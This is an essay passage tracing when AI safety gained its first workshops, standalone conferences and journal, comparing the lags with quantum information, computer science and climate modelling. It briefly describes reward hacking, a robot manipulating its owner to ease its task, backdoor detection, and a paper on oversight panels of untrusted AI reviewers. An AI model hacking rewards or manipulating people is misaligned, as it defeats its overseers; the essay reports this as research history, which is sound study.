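A fair test of whether a textbook teaches agreed methods is whether readers can check their work. Readers of Wilkes, Wheeler and Gill could run their programs, readers of Nielsen and Chuang could follow a proof, and readers of Washington and Parkinson could compare a simulation with measurements. Readers of Hendrycks can correctly calculate a system's reliability, but they have no comparable way to check whether a plan for controlling a very capable AI would work. The Atlas and Lambert's book come closer because they teach techniques that readers can try on today's models, though success there may not carry over to more capable ones.

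| Field | Strict count | Loose count | Lag from early start (years) | Lag from late start (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety | 2024, Hendrycks (2025 in print) | 2023, Huang and colleagues | 24 strict, 23 loose | 8 strict, 7 loose |
| Quantum information | About 2000, Nielsen and Chuang | Possibly a year or two earlier | About 19 | About 6 |
| Computer science | 1951, Wilkes, Wheeler and Gill | 1950, their privately circulated report | 6 strict, 5 loose | 2 strict, 1 loose |
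| Climate modelling | 1986, Washington and Parkinson | Earlier, no secure date | 36 strict | 30 strict |

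## First workshops inside larger conferences

AI safety had its first workshop eight years before its first textbook, partly because organising a workshop takes far less work than writing a textbook. A workshop is a meeting of a day or two inside a larger conference, whose organisers select the workshops and give them rooms. The main hosts in machine learning are the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) and the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS, called NIPS until 2018).

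### How a workshop works

To hold a workshop at a larger conference, a few researchers first send a proposal to the conference's workshop chairs. In *Guidance for ICLR 2026 Workshop Proposals*, Araujo, Dieng and colleagues ask for a summary, a draft timetable, speakers, biographies of the organisers (eight at most) and an estimate of the audience. Proposals were due on 10 October 2025, and the chairs promised an answer by 1 December. Successful organisers had until 1 March to collect papers, review them and send out decisions. ICLR gave each workshop a room in Rio de Janeiro from nine to five on 26 or 27 April, less than seven months after proposals were due.

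Holding a workshop inside a larger conference is also cheap. NeurIPS gives each workshop a room and some free registrations, although it does not pay for travel. The organisers don't have to persuade people to come to the city either, because they are already coming for the main conference.

Chairs accept a workshop because they expect the topic to interest their attendees and trust the organisers to run the day. They decide before anyone has submitted a paper, so acceptance is not a judgement on whether the research is right. The decision can also be quite personal. Neu and Paquette (2026), in *Announcing the ICML 2026 Workshops and Affinity Workshops*, explain that they judged 247 proposals without outside reviewers. They cut the list to about 70, all of which they thought would have made great workshops, then compared proposals on similar topics and chose 44. They acknowledge that some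 of these choices reflected their "personal taste as scientists".

The organisers then review the papers, usually lightly, and most workshops publish no formal proceedings. Reviewers for the 2024 ICML workshop on mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks compute their answers, did not know who had written the papers. But the workshop was "non-archival", so a paper presented there did not count as published and could still go to a journal or conference. The call for the 2026 edition, in the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop's *Mech Interp Workshop @ ICML 2026*, was open to both unpublished work and papers that ICML had already accepted for its main programme. A workshop paper can therefore be anything from a first attempt to a finished result.

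### The first workshop: 2016

The first clear candidate is "Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild", held at ICML in New York on 23 June 2016. In the call for papers, Steinhardt (2016) asked how anyone can be confident that a system that worked well in the past will keep working when its inputs change, giving self-driving cars and automated surgery as examples. Engineers with no interest in AI safety would ask the same question, so the workshop may not belong on the strict count.

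I think it does belong there, or at least the evidence favours it.

The call also covered how an autonomous agent should act in a radically new situation when it is unsure what it is meant to achieve, and how people can monitor a large system well enough to step in when something goes wrong. The stated aim was AI that is "robust and beneficial in the long run". Two of the six organisers, Andrew Critch and Jessica Taylor, worked at MIRI.

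A workable rule is to include a workshop on reliability under changed data in the strict count only if its organisers also ask how people can keep control of the system. The 2016 workshop meets this condition. A 2019 workshop at ICML, "Uncertainty & Robustness in Deep Learning", belongs in the loose count. Its leading example was a network that has learned to read handwritten digits and confidently labels a picture of a cat as a digit. The organisers presented solving this problem as a way to make neural networks work better in the real world, though it would also help AI safety.

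Steinhardt also co-wrote "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", which came out in the same week as the 2016 workshop and marks the field's late start. The lag from the late start is therefore zero, but the paper did not cause the workshop, since the call for papers had gone out in April. Both came from the same small group of people who had been working on these questions for some time.

Steinhardt (2016) announced a second edition of the workshop for 9 December, at NIPS in Barcelona. According to NeurIPS's *Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild*, its organisers were interested in systems operating at a scale that makes human monitoring "difficult or infeasible". The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), a research centre at Cambridge, counted 29 papers and described them all as AI safety. As a co-sponsor, CSER had an interest in describing them that way, but the Future of Life Institute,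 a non-profit concerned with extreme risks from technology, reached a similar view. In its report on the conference, the institute classed two other events, on law and on interpretable models, as near-term safety, and noted that the reliability workshop "also covered long-term problems".

*Aligned Artificial Intelligence*, by Hadfield-Menell, Steinhardt and colleagues, describes a workshop at NIPS on 9 December 2017 about getting AI systems to pursue what their users and society want. It compares the problem to misaligned incentives between people and notes that learning systems already "hack" their rewards. The workshop's topics included learning goals from human feedback and coping with users who give incomplete instructions or make mistakes. This workshop meets even a narrow definition of AI safety, so the first workshop under that definition took place in 2016 or, if the 2016 workshops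 don't qualify, in 2017.

### Ethics and fairness

Counting workshops on ethics would give an earlier date. The page for the *3rd International Workshop on AI, Ethics and Society*, held in San Francisco in February 2017, mentions two earlier workshops, at the 2015 and 2016 conferences of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). The subject was the ethical and social implications of building AI, which is much broader than AI safety. The 2017 programme had a talk on why AI practitioners should learn ethics and another on attitudes to AI systems that rebel.

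The 2015 workshop belongs in the loose count because part of it was about the field's central problem. At the workshop, Nate Soares of MIRI and his colleagues presented "Corrigibility", the paper that introduced that term. DeChant's course at Columbia is in the loose count for the same reason.

A workshop entirely on fairness fails that test. Fairness researchers study, for example, whether a lending algorithm treats similar applicants differently by race. The harm can be serious, but the system is usually doing what its owners built it to do, and nobody has lost control of it. Some people in AI safety would count fairness. The organisers of a 2019 safety workshop listed it beside reward hacking because they saw both as failures to specify what a system should do. Including fairness would move the loose date to 2014, when NIPS hosted a workshop on fairness, accountability and transparency.

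The strict lags are therefore 16 years from the early start and zero from the late one, and the loose lags are 15 and −1. The loose date is only one year before the strict one, compared with 19 years for courses in quantum information.

### From general workshops to specialised ones

Three safety workshops took place in 2019, each at a different conference. The first was SafeAI, held at AAAI in Honolulu on 27 January. Unlike most workshops, it published its papers, 22 in all (Espinoza, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues, *Proceedings of the AAAI Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety 2019*, 2019). The prize for the best paper went to a team from IBM for a way to detect backdoors, or hidden triggers, in neural networks. According to CSER's *SafeAI Workshop* (2019), the reasons for holding such meetings are to embed safety in the wider field and to give safety researchers somewhere to publish.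 Many of the same people ran a two-day workshop at IJCAI in Macao that August (*The IJCAI-19 Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety*, 2019), and a second SafeAI took place in New York in February 2020 (Espinoza, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, *Proceedings of the Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety (SafeAI 2020)*, 2020).

The other 2019 workshop was "Safe Machine Learning", held at ICLR in New Orleans on 6 May. That was the first year ICLR hosted workshops on particular topics. About 100 people came. According to Krakovna's *ICLR Safe ML Workshop Report* (2019), one of the main goals was to bring together researchers working on near-term and long-term safety. Of the 35 accepted papers, 14 were on adversarial examples and only five were on long-term safety.

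One of the five long-term papers dealt with systems that change the world to make their own task easier. For example, a household robot that must predict whether its owner will want coffee could wake the owner early, when the answer is easier to guess. Another paper tested agents in games where the visible score differed from the true goal. A "quantilizing" agent, which picks at random from the better options instead of always taking the highest-scoring one, did better on the true goal than an ordinary learning agent or one that imitated examples. Panellists warned that solutions to near-term problems might not transfer to long-term problems, even similar ones.

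Later workshops were less regular. A workshop at ICLR in May 2021 covered attacks against models and constraints that a safe system should satisfy, such as a self-driving car not hitting pedestrians (Chen, Xie and colleagues, *Security and Safety in Machine Learning Systems*). The "Workshop on Machine Learning Safety" followed on 9 December 2022, the virtual day of NeurIPS (Sedghi, Lin and colleagues, 2022, *Announcing the NeurIPS 2022 Workshops*). Its topics were close to those of Hendrycks's online course and included Trojans, corrigibility and the use of machine learning for cyberdefence.

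In 2024 ICML hosted the first academic workshop on mechanistic interpretability. Lee and Arcuschin Moreno, in *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability*, report that the second, at NeurIPS in 2025, attracted over 600 people, six times as many as the ICLR safety workshop in 2019. They proposed the third, for ICML 2026, partly because not knowing how neural networks work causes problems for safety. But many people study the subject out of scientific curiosity, so these workshops are in the loose count. Attendance of 600 is also not unusual for a popular topic. The organisers of a 2025 ICLR workshop on world models (systems that learn to simulate their surroundings) reported more than 1,500 participants.

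### The 2025 and 2026 programmes

The table below counts a workshop as a safety workshop if its title contains the word "safety", or the word "alignment" in the sense of making AI do what people want. The second condition excludes workshops on "representational alignment", which compare the inner workings of artificial networks and brains. The figures come from the official lists by Sui, Alquier and colleagues, in *Workshops at ICLR 2025*, and by ICLR, Neu and Paquette, and NeurIPS (2026). The numbers of ICLR proposals for 2026 are from ICLR (2026). NeurIPS will hold its 2026 workshops in December.

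| Conference | Proposals | Accepted | "Safety" in title | "Alignment" in title |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR 2025 | 122 | 40 | 0 | 1 |
| ICLR 2026 | 151 (135 valid) | 40 | 2 | 1 |
| ICML 2026 | 247 | 44 | 2 | 1 |
| NeurIPS 2026 | 477 (454 valid) | 102 | 2 | 1 |

That makes nine of 186 workshops for 2026, or about 5%. Three of the nine are editions of one series, "Agents in the Wild: Safety, Security, and Beyond"; each of the three conferences accepted one. Counting titles with "aligning" or "aligned" would add three.

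This rule wrongly includes some workshops and misses others. It includes the NeurIPS workshop on child safety, which may have little to do with the rest of the field, and an ICLR workshop on fairness in alignment procedures. It misses ICML's workshops on mechanistic interpretability and technical AI governance. It also misses "Catch, Adapt, and Operate", an ICLR workshop on monitoring models as their data changes, which is close to the subject of the 2016 workshops. A count based on workshop descriptions would be higher, but would depend much more on who did the counting.

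The hardest case to classify is ICLR's 2026 workshop on recursive self-improvement, or AI systems that improve themselves. Its subject is as close to AI safety as that of any workshop on the list, and is exactly what I. J. Good warned about in 1965. But the organisers wanted to know how to build powerful and reliable self-improving systems, and governing them was only a small part of the plan. The workshop should not count, because its purpose was mostly the opposite of AI safety's.

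These numbers are a poor measure of how fast the field is growing, because the host conferences limit how many workshops any one topic can have. ICLR's chairs accept only one proposal when several strong ones overlap. At ICML in 2026, at least 60 proposals had some version of "agentic AI" in the title, and the chairs accepted a handful. A topic could therefore attract ten times as many researchers and still get one or two workshops a year.

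Workshop places at NeurIPS have also become harder to win. The conference accepted 63 of 106 proposals (59%) in 2022 and 22% of valid proposals in 2026. The "Workshop on Machine Learning Safety" was accepted when most proposals were, so its acceptance is weaker evidence of the organisers' interest in the topic than acceptance in 2026 would be.

### No clear equivalent in the older fields

None of the three older fields has a first workshop that can be dated in the same way. Quantum information comes closest, because its researchers presented papers at conferences on theoretical computer science. Ethan Bernstein and Umesh Vazirani presented their work on quantum Turing machines at the Symposium on Theory of Computing in 1993. The autumn 1994 Symposium on Foundations of Computer Science, the other leading theory conference, accepted Peter Shor's paper and one by Dan Simon that the Symposium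 on Theory of Computing had rejected.

A paper on the main programme has passed a stricter test than a workshop proposal, since the referees judge the result itself. But one or two people can write a paper, while a workshop needs enough people to fill a room for a day. Charles Bennett and Gilles Brassard presented BB84, their method for sharing secret keys, at a conference in Bangalore in 1984, when hardly anyone else worked on the subject. Counting their paper as a workshop would give quantum information a lag of three years, which would reflect the inventiveness of two people more than the state of the field.

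Computer science has the same problem. In September 1940, at a meeting of the American Mathematical Society in New Hampshire, George Stibitz of Bell Labs demonstrated how to operate a calculating machine in New York by teletype. John von Neumann and Norbert Wiener were in the audience. This was a single demonstration five years before the field's early start, and the machine could do only arithmetic.

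Climate modellers needed a workshop even less. Most were meteorologists, so they could present a model at an ordinary meteorological meeting without anyone having to recognise climate modelling as a separate subject.

Because dates are missing for the older fields, the workshop lags for AI safety cannot show whether it was faster or slower than they were. The missing dates do not mean that the older fields were slow, since their researchers could reach an established audience through ordinary papers and talks. AI safety researchers could also do this by 2016, when the main programme of NIPS included a paper on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning.

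## First standalone conferences and journals

A standalone conference doesn't need anyone's approval, as a workshop does, but its organisers must find the venue, the audience and the money themselves. AI safety had its first recurring conference open to outsiders in about 2025, nine years after its first workshop. Its first peer-reviewed journal opened to all submissions in October 2026 and had not yet published a paper.

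### Invitations, summits and broader subjects

A standalone conference is a meeting devoted to the field, with its own programme and organisers who intend to repeat it. The intention to repeat matters because a single donor can pay for one meeting, but a series needs people who want to come back.

Many early meetings in a new field are by invitation, and the organisers invite people they already know. These meetings mostly reflect how well connected the organisers are, so the strict count includes a conference only if people the organisers have never met can apply to present their work. The loose count includes one-off research meetings held by invitation, because researchers still gathered to discuss the field.

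Neither count includes policy summits. Summits may affect AI safety more than any conference does, but governments go to them to negotiate a statement, and researchers don't go to present results. One example is the AI Action Summit, which France hosted in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. Center for AI Policy's *IASEAI '25* (2025) reports that the US and the UK declined to sign the summit's pledges, and that the American vice president, JD Vance, said overregulation could "strangle" AI development.

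Conferences on broader subjects follow the same rule as mixed university courses, with half of the programme as the cutoff for the strict count.

Both counts exclude MIRI's early yearly summits and its November 2012 research workshop. The summits were for people outside the field, much like a popular book, and the workshop was closer to AI Safety Camp than to a conference.

### Puerto Rico, Pittsburgh and Asilomar

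In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute invited AI researchers and others to Puerto Rico to discuss where AI was heading. The institute then published an open letter calling for research to make AI "robust and beneficial", and many AI researchers signed it. A year later, Steinhardt used the same phrase in the call for the first ICML safety workshop.

By the loose count, the first conference was the 2015 Puerto Rico meeting, 15 years after the early start date and one year before the late one. It doesn't qualify under the strict count because the institute chose the guests and outsiders could not apply to speak.

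In June 2016 the White House's science office and Carnegie Mellon University held a workshop in Pittsburgh on safety and control for AI. Its title describes AI safety almost exactly, and it was effectively a standalone conference because no larger conference hosted it. But it was one of four public events on AI that the office co-hosted that year, each on a different topic, and there is no sign that anyone planned to repeat it.

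The Future of Life Institute held another invitation-only meeting in January 2017, at Asilomar in California, where the participants agreed on a list of principles for developing AI. Two similar meetings in two years by the same organiser could be considered the start of a series, which would support a strict date of 2015, but only if the requirement that outsiders can apply is dropped. Without that requirement, any private group that met regularly would have a conference.

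### Ethics, fairness and security

The AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES) has its own proceedings and takes papers from anyone. The archive on AIES's *Keynote Speakers* page (2026) goes back to 2018. The conference has almost the same name as the AAAI workshops from 2015 to 2017, and it looks like their successor.

The ninth AIES took place in Malmö, Sweden, from 12 to 14 October 2026. *What's on the programme at #AIES2026?* (Smith, 2026) lists four keynote talks: Sandra Wachter on threats to human rights protection, Stefan Larsson on AI in the Nordic public sector, Irina Shklovski on the limits of responsible AI, and Tadayoshi Kohno on what AI ethics can learn from computer security. Kohno's talk is the closest to AI safety, but it is mainly about a neighbouring field. The programme's organisers come from computer science, law and policy, the social sciences, and ethics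 and philosophy, according to AAAI (2026). AIES is therefore in the loose count. Readers who would exclude one-off meetings can use it instead of Puerto Rico, which moves the loose date to 2018 and the lags to 18 years and two years.

The Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency also began in 2018, but it does not count, for the same reason as the fairness workshops. The IEEE Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning (SaTML), which began in 2023, is closer to AI safety. Its subjects include attacks on models and the privacy of training data, so it covers roughly the same part of the field as *Machine Learning Safety*, the 2023 book by Huang and colleagues. Both belong in the loose count.

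### The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI

The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI) held its first conference on 6 and 7 February 2025 at the Paris headquarters of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. OECD's *Artificial intelligence update and media planner* (2025) lists it as "inaugural", which suggests the association expected to hold more. Speakers included Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on neural networks, and Joseph Stiglitz, who had also been a guest in DeChant's course at Columbia. Attendance was free and the conference was livestreamed, according to the OECD.

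Participation was "by invitation only", but according to Civic Tech Field Guide's *Conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI)*, people could apply for an invitation by submitting a statement of interest or an abstract for a talk or poster. This was in effect an ordinary application process, so a student with a good abstract and no contacts could get in, at least in principle, which was not true of Puerto Rico or Asilomar.

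One reason to doubt that IASEAI belongs on the strict count is that it was partly a political event. It took place just before the AI Action Summit and ended with a ten-point call to action for policymakers, researchers and industry leaders. ICT4Peace, which took part, says the audience came from universities, companies, governments and civil society. But the participants were not negotiating on behalf of their governments, and they could present research, so it was not a policy summit.

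The second doubt is whether the conferences were mainly about AI safety. The association's name includes ethics, and some of its sessions would fit easily into AIES. Rutgers AI Ethics Lab's *Safety & Ethics Presentation at UNESCO, Paris* describes a 2026 panel on trends in AI governance, an index of AI and democratic values, and another index of AI and human rights. Without a count of talks by subject, it is hard to tell whether AI safety made up half of either programme. The best evidence that it did in 2025 comes from a Center for AI Policy representative, who thought the conference mainly attracted people already committed to AI safety. The representative regretted the absence of sceptics of regulation, but an audience from within the field supports counting it as an AI safety conference.

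The association held its second conference on 24 and 25 February 2026, again in Paris, according to an attendee's record, Maastricht University's *Second annual conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI*. The Gentle Light's *AI safety in Paris raised questions about global governance* reports that more than 800 people from 65 countries came to UNESCO House. That page is a short summary of a press article, so the figure is rough. If it is about right, the audience was nearly three quarters the size of the field's estimated full-time workforce in 2025. Many of the 800 must have come from neighbouring subjects, which again suggests that the programme was broad.

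On balance, IASEAI is a reasonable choice for the strict count, with a date of 2025 and lags of 25 and nine years. The main alternative is the Technical AI Safety Conference, held in Tokyo in 2024. Its narrower subject fits the definition better, but there is less evidence that its organisers already planned a series in 2024 or that strangers could apply to speak. A reader who finds IASEAI too broad can use the Tokyo conference instead, which makes the strict date only a year earlier.

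### Meetings on part of the field

The Alignment Workshop, run by the research organisation FAR.AI, is the hardest event to classify. *London Alignment Workshop*, the organisers' page on the edition of 2 and 3 March 2026, lists five earlier editions, in San Francisco, New Orleans, Vienna, Singapore and San Diego. The stated aim was to understand the potential risks from AGI and find ways to mitigate them, which is the central concern of AI safety. It is a workshop in name only, since no larger conference selects it for its programme.

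The workshop does seem to draw on other conferences' audiences, though. NeurIPS met in New Orleans in 2023 and San Diego in 2025, ICML met in Vienna in 2024, and ICLR met in Singapore in 2025. People who had already paid to fly there could stay two more days for the workshop. The American Mathematical Society did much the same with its quantum computing course in 2000. The workshop is only in the loose count because its organisers mostly bring in established researchers. Without the rule about outsiders, the strict date would be about 2023, when the San Francisco meeting took place.

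ILIAD is a conference series on the mathematical side of alignment. The 2025 edition, called ODYSSEY, was unusual among these meetings in having peer-reviewed proceedings. The series covers one branch of the field, so it is comparable to the workshops on mechanistic interpretability.

The International Association for Artificial Intelligence Ethics held its third AI Safety Compass conference in Seoul on 26 May 2026. If the conference is annual, it began in 2024, a year before IASEAI. Asia Today's *“AI 에이전트, 성능보다 통제가 중요”…보안·신뢰 경쟁 본격화* (2026) reports that the theme was the security of AI agents and how companies can earn trust. Kim Myung-joo, who directs South Korea's AI safety institute, advised companies to give each agent a traceable identity and only the permissions it needs. He also recommended a kill switch that cuts an agent off from outside services when it misbehaves, for example by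 trading shares recklessly. The advice is clearly about control, but the conference was more a business event than a place to present research, so it is on the loose count.

The Curve, a yearly conference on the future of AI that also began in 2024, is at most a loose case of a standalone AI safety conference. In *The Curve Bends You*, Zvi recalls that the first one brought people who were worried about AI together with people who wanted to speed it up, for debates and a tabletop exercise. By the third, in October 2026, the audience had shifted towards AI companies and Washington, and the whole conference ran by default under the Chatham House rule, so participants could repeat what they heard but not reveal who had said it or where that person worked. This helps people from AI companies speak frankly, but it is close to the opposite of how a scientific conference works, since researchers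 give talks partly to get credit for their results.

### The older fields

The 1981 Endicott House meeting is quantum information's equivalent of Puerto Rico. It had about 50 participants, covered physics and computation in general, and became famous because of one talk. The loose count includes it, with a lag of zero years from the early start. Leaving out Puerto Rico would then be inconsistent, because far more of the discussion there was about AI safety. The Gaithersburg conference of August 1994 was wholly on quantum computation, but it is also a loose case because nobody seems to have planned it as a series.

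Quantum information's first standalone conference, counted strictly, was the Conference on Quantum Information Processing (QIP), which first met in Aarhus, Denmark, in 1998. Its list of past meetings shows one every year since, usually in a new city. Physicists working on quantum communication may have had their own regular meeting before 1998, so counting conferences on a single branch of the field would probably give an earlier date. QIP began 17 years after Feynman's talk and four years after Shor's algorithm. IASEAI took eight years longer than QIP from the early start and five years longer from the late one.

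QIP is also much more selective than IASEAI appears to be. Under the QIP charter, a programme committee of at least 15 people chooses the talks, typically 40 to 60 of them. The organisers accept nearly every poster unless it is off-topic or clearly wrong, because many researchers can get travel money only if they are presenting something. A steering committee of nine chooses the location after participants hold an advisory vote on the proposals at an open session. Three members leave the steering committee each year, so the conference does not depend on any one organiser. Recent editions had nearly 1,000 participants, according to QIP, and the next will be in Singapore in February 2027.

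Computer science reached this stage sooner than either. In January 1947 Howard Aiken hosted a symposium at Harvard on large-scale digital calculating machinery. That September, the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) was founded at a meeting at Columbia, where Eckert and Grosch were teaching their courses, and its members began to hold regular meetings straight away. Both came two years after von Neumann's EDVAC report and two years before the EDSAC, the first practical stored-program computer, ran. People building computers in different places had engineering problems in common and could learn from one another's machines.

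Climate modellers also met early, but not regularly. A conference at Princeton from 26 to 28 October 1955 covered numerical simulation of the general circulation of the atmosphere. It took place only months after Norman Phillips finished his model and before he published it. The loose count includes this conference, with a lag of five years from the early start. The proceedings came out in 1960, by which time Yale Mintz and Cecil Leith were already working on their own models.

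An international conference in Stockholm in 1974 had climate modelling in its title, but it was a single meeting. Climate modellers could present their work at meteorological conferences, so they needed a separate series less urgently than AI safety researchers, who had no parent field with meetings of that kind. The date of the first standalone conference series on climate modelling is uncertain.

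| Field | Strict count | Loose count | Lag from early start (years) | Lag from late start (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety | 2025, IASEAI in Paris | 2015, Puerto Rico meeting | 25 strict, 15 loose | 9 strict, −1 loose |
| Quantum information | 1998, QIP in Aarhus | 1981, Endicott House meeting | 17 strict, 0 loose | 4 strict, −13 loose |
| Computer science | 1947, ACM | 1947, Harvard symposium | 2 on both counts | −2 on both counts |
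| Climate modelling | No secure date | 1955, Princeton conference | 5 loose | −1 loose |

### Conferences that don't publish

QIP is the leading conference in quantum information, though it publishes no proceedings. It aims to show the best research of the preceding year, so speakers often present work that has already appeared in a journal or at another conference. Researchers still compete to speak there because being selected shows the field that a committee of experts thought their work worth hearing.

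This works in quantum information because researchers can publish elsewhere. Physicists have physics journals, and computer scientists have conferences such as the Symposium on Foundations of Computer Science. The editors of the new Alignment Journal think that alignment researchers have no equivalent. In their plans for the journal, they complained that traditional journals are slow and often unfamiliar with the subject, while machine-learning conferences put too much weight on short-term gains in performance. Workshops filter papers poorly and don't publish them formally. Posts on the Alignment Forum appear at once, but only the most popular ones get a thorough expert review.

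Machine-learning conferences now accept AI safety papers in large numbers, so most people in the field can publish somewhere. Conceptual and theoretical work has too few venues, especially if it doesn't involve today's models. Such work made up most of the field's output before 2016 and is now a small part of it.

### The Alignment Journal

The founders considered starting a conference instead, the more usual choice in machine learning. They decided against it partly because papers would have to wait for a yearly deadline, and partly because organising a physical meeting is a lot of extra work for people whose main aim is to improve peer review. They also wanted reviewers from neighbouring disciplines. A large conference can draw its reviewers from the people who submit papers, but this leaves out mathematicians or philosophers who never submit. They may add a conference later.

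The Alignment Journal requires a paper's main claim to matter even without "any particular model, dataset, or benchmark". Theorems, impossibility results and precise conceptual arguments all meet this requirement. The editors reject benchmarks without review, along with capability tests that add nothing to theory. They also want failed attempts if the researchers can explain the failure. Work on governance and the social effects of AI is mostly out of scope for now. The journal will therefore serve one branch of AI safety, though its stated purpose is to help solve the field's central problem, designing a superintelligent AI that shares human values.

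One of the papers under review on the Alignment Journal home page, *Delegating Authorization to Misaligned Agents*, is a good example. Suppose an AI agent proposes actions faster than a person can check them, so the person hands the checking to a panel of other AI systems, none of which is fully trustworthy. Each reviewer reports whether the action would be better for its own goals than some baseline. The panel approves the action if at most $k$ reviewers object. This protects the person if, whichever $k$ reviewers one removes, the person's gain $u$ can be written in terms of the remaining reviewers' gains $u_i$:

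$$u = \sum_i w_i u_i + c, \qquad w_i \ge 0,\quad c \ge 0$$

If at most $k$ reviewers object, none of the others loses by the action, so every term on the right is zero or more and the person can't lose either. For example, suppose $k = 0$ and a company wants low costs and few accidents. One of its reviewers cares only about costs and the other only about accidents. Neither shares the company's goals, but any action that both approve is good for the company, or at least harmless. The harder part of the result is that the condition is also necessary, so no weaker one would give the same guarantee.

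The weighted sum is the same kind of formula as Harsanyi's in Russell's course at Berkeley. The result no longer holds in general if the reviewers vote strategically and the panel tolerates objections, even when each reviewer is individually aligned. A theorem like this could apply to systems that haven't been built yet, but only if someone knows enough about the reviewers' goals to check the condition, which nobody currently does.

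The editors also pay reviewers. They published one possible scale before the launch, in which a reviewer of a paper with $p$ pages earns, in dollars,

$$q\,(100 + 20p) + 100w + 300a$$

Here $q$ is 2 for an excellent review and 1 otherwise, $w$ is the number of weeks by which the review beats a four-week deadline, and $a$ is 1 if the reviewer also writes a public summary of the paper's strengths and weaknesses, and 0 if not. A standard review of a 20-page paper would earn \$600 if delivered a week early. An excellent one, delivered two weeks early with the summary, would earn \$1,500. The founders had tried a simpler version on the ODYSSEY proceedings, at about \$850 a paper. Reviewers sent their first reports promptly but were slower to reply to the researchers afterwards. The founders also expect the payments to cause some trouble, because editors might favour their friends, people at other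 universities might find the arrangement suspicious, and some government employees can't accept the money.

The journal has eight senior editors, including Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who helped organise the 2017 workshop on aligned AI. Paul Christiano, who spoke in Sadigh's seminar at Stanford, is an adviser. Philanthropic funds support the journal, mainly the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which paid for the first year. The editors plan to make the journal an independent non-profit, but for now it depends on a few donors, as many of the online courses did at first.

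In early September 2026, the editors of *The Alignment Journal* began inviting selected researchers to submit papers, and on 22 October they opened submissions to everyone (MacKinlay, Murfet et al., 2026). The home page that day showed four papers under review and none published, and those four had only three of the nine reviewers they needed. The journal could publish its first paper before the end of 2026, but that would need quick work. AI safety therefore had no dedicated peer-reviewed journal in operation by late October 2026, 26 years after the early start date and ten years after the late one.

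Journals on related subjects have appeared sooner. Inderscience's *First issue* (2026) announced a journal on AI governance and human rights that April. The journal covers privacy, equality and discrimination, so it is about as closely related to AI safety as AIES is.

### Journals in the older fields

Quantum information got its first dedicated journal, *Quantum Information & Computation*, in 2001, seven years after Shor's algorithm. By then, QIP had met four times. In computer science, the *Journal of the ACM* began in 1954, seven years after the association was founded. *Mathematical Tables and Other Aids to Computation*, which began in 1943, was a partial forerunner, but it was mostly for people who needed tables of numbers.

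The first climate modelling journal is harder to date. *Climate Dynamics*, from about 1986, is the best early candidate, though it covers the behaviour of the climate as well as models of it. Journals with modelling in the title came about two decades later. Meteorologists already had good journals, and Phillips published his model in one of them, so the wait probably did the field little harm.

| Field | First dedicated journal | Lag from early start (years) | Lag from late start (years) |
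|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety | None had published by 22 October 2026 | At least 26 | At least 10 |
| Quantum information | 2001, *Quantum Information & Computation* | 20 | 7 |
| Computer science | 1954, *Journal of the ACM* | 9 | 5 |
| Climate modelling | About 1986, *Climate Dynamics* (loose) | 36 | 30 |

In all three older fields, the first conference on the loose count came before the first journal, by seven to 31 years. Journals were also more useful to researchers in 1954 than they are now. Someone at Cambridge who wanted to read about a new method from Princeton needed a printed copy, and Wilkes had only one night to read von Neumann's report. Anyone can read an alignment paper online the day its writers post it. The Alignment Journal can add a careful judgement of whether the paper is right, but its editors will have to convince busy researchers that this is worth waiting some weeks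 for.

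## Whether AI safety reached these milestones faster

AI safety took longer than quantum information and computer science to reach almost every milestone. It was clearly quicker than climate modelling only in getting its first textbook. The table shows how many years each field took to get its first course, textbook and standalone conference, counted from two starting years: 2000 and 2016 for AI safety, 1981 and 1994 for quantum information, 1945 and 1949 for computer science, and 1950 and 1956 for climate modelling. It omits workshops because the older fields have no clear equivalent.

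| Milestone | Field | Strict date | Lag from early start | Lag from late start | Loose date | Lag from early start | Lag from late start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Course | AI safety | 2018 | 18 | 2 | 2018 | 18 | 2 |
| Course | Quantum information | 1997 | 16 | 3 | 1978 | −3 | −16 |
| Course | Computer science | 1946 | 1 | −3 | 1946 | 1 | −3 |
| Course | Climate modelling | – | – | – | – | – | – |
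| Textbook | AI safety | 2024 | 24 | 8 | 2023 | 23 | 7 |
| Textbook | Quantum information | About 2000 | 19 | 6 | 1998–99 | 17–18 | 4–5 |
| Textbook | Computer science | 1951 | 6 | 2 | 1950 | 5 | 1 |
| Textbook | Climate modelling | 1986 | 36 | 30 | – | – | – |
| Conference | AI safety | 2025 | 25 | 9 | 2015 | 15 | −1 |
| Conference | Quantum information | 1998 | 17 | 4 | 1981 | 0 | −13 |
| Conference | Computer science | 1947 | 2 | −2 | 1947 | 2 | −2 |
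| Conference | Climate modelling | – | – | – | 1955 | 5 | −1 |

### Which rankings survive a change of definition

AI safety's early and late start years are further apart than any other field's, so counting from the late year shortens its time to every milestone the most. The reduction is three years more than for quantum information, ten more than for climate modelling and 12 more than for computer science. AI safety goes from slower to faster than another field only if it was behind by less than that difference when counting from the early year.

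On the strict count, moving from the early start to the late one changes the order once. AI safety's first course took two years longer than quantum information's when counted from the early start, and one year less when counted from the late one. AI safety's first textbook goes from five years slower to two years slower, and its first conference from eight years slower to five. Computer science had a lead of 17 to 23 years, so AI safety is still slower after gaining 12 years.

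The one reversal depends on uncertain dates. In May 2018, Everitt and colleagues cited Stanford's AI safety course with the year 2017, so the seminar may have had an earlier run, or its web page may have gone up the year before. A 2017 course would have lags of 17 years and one year, which leaves the order unchanged. But if somebody taught a quantum information course in 1995, two years before Preskill, its lag from Shor's algorithm would be one year, and AI safety's 2018 course would be slower from both start years.

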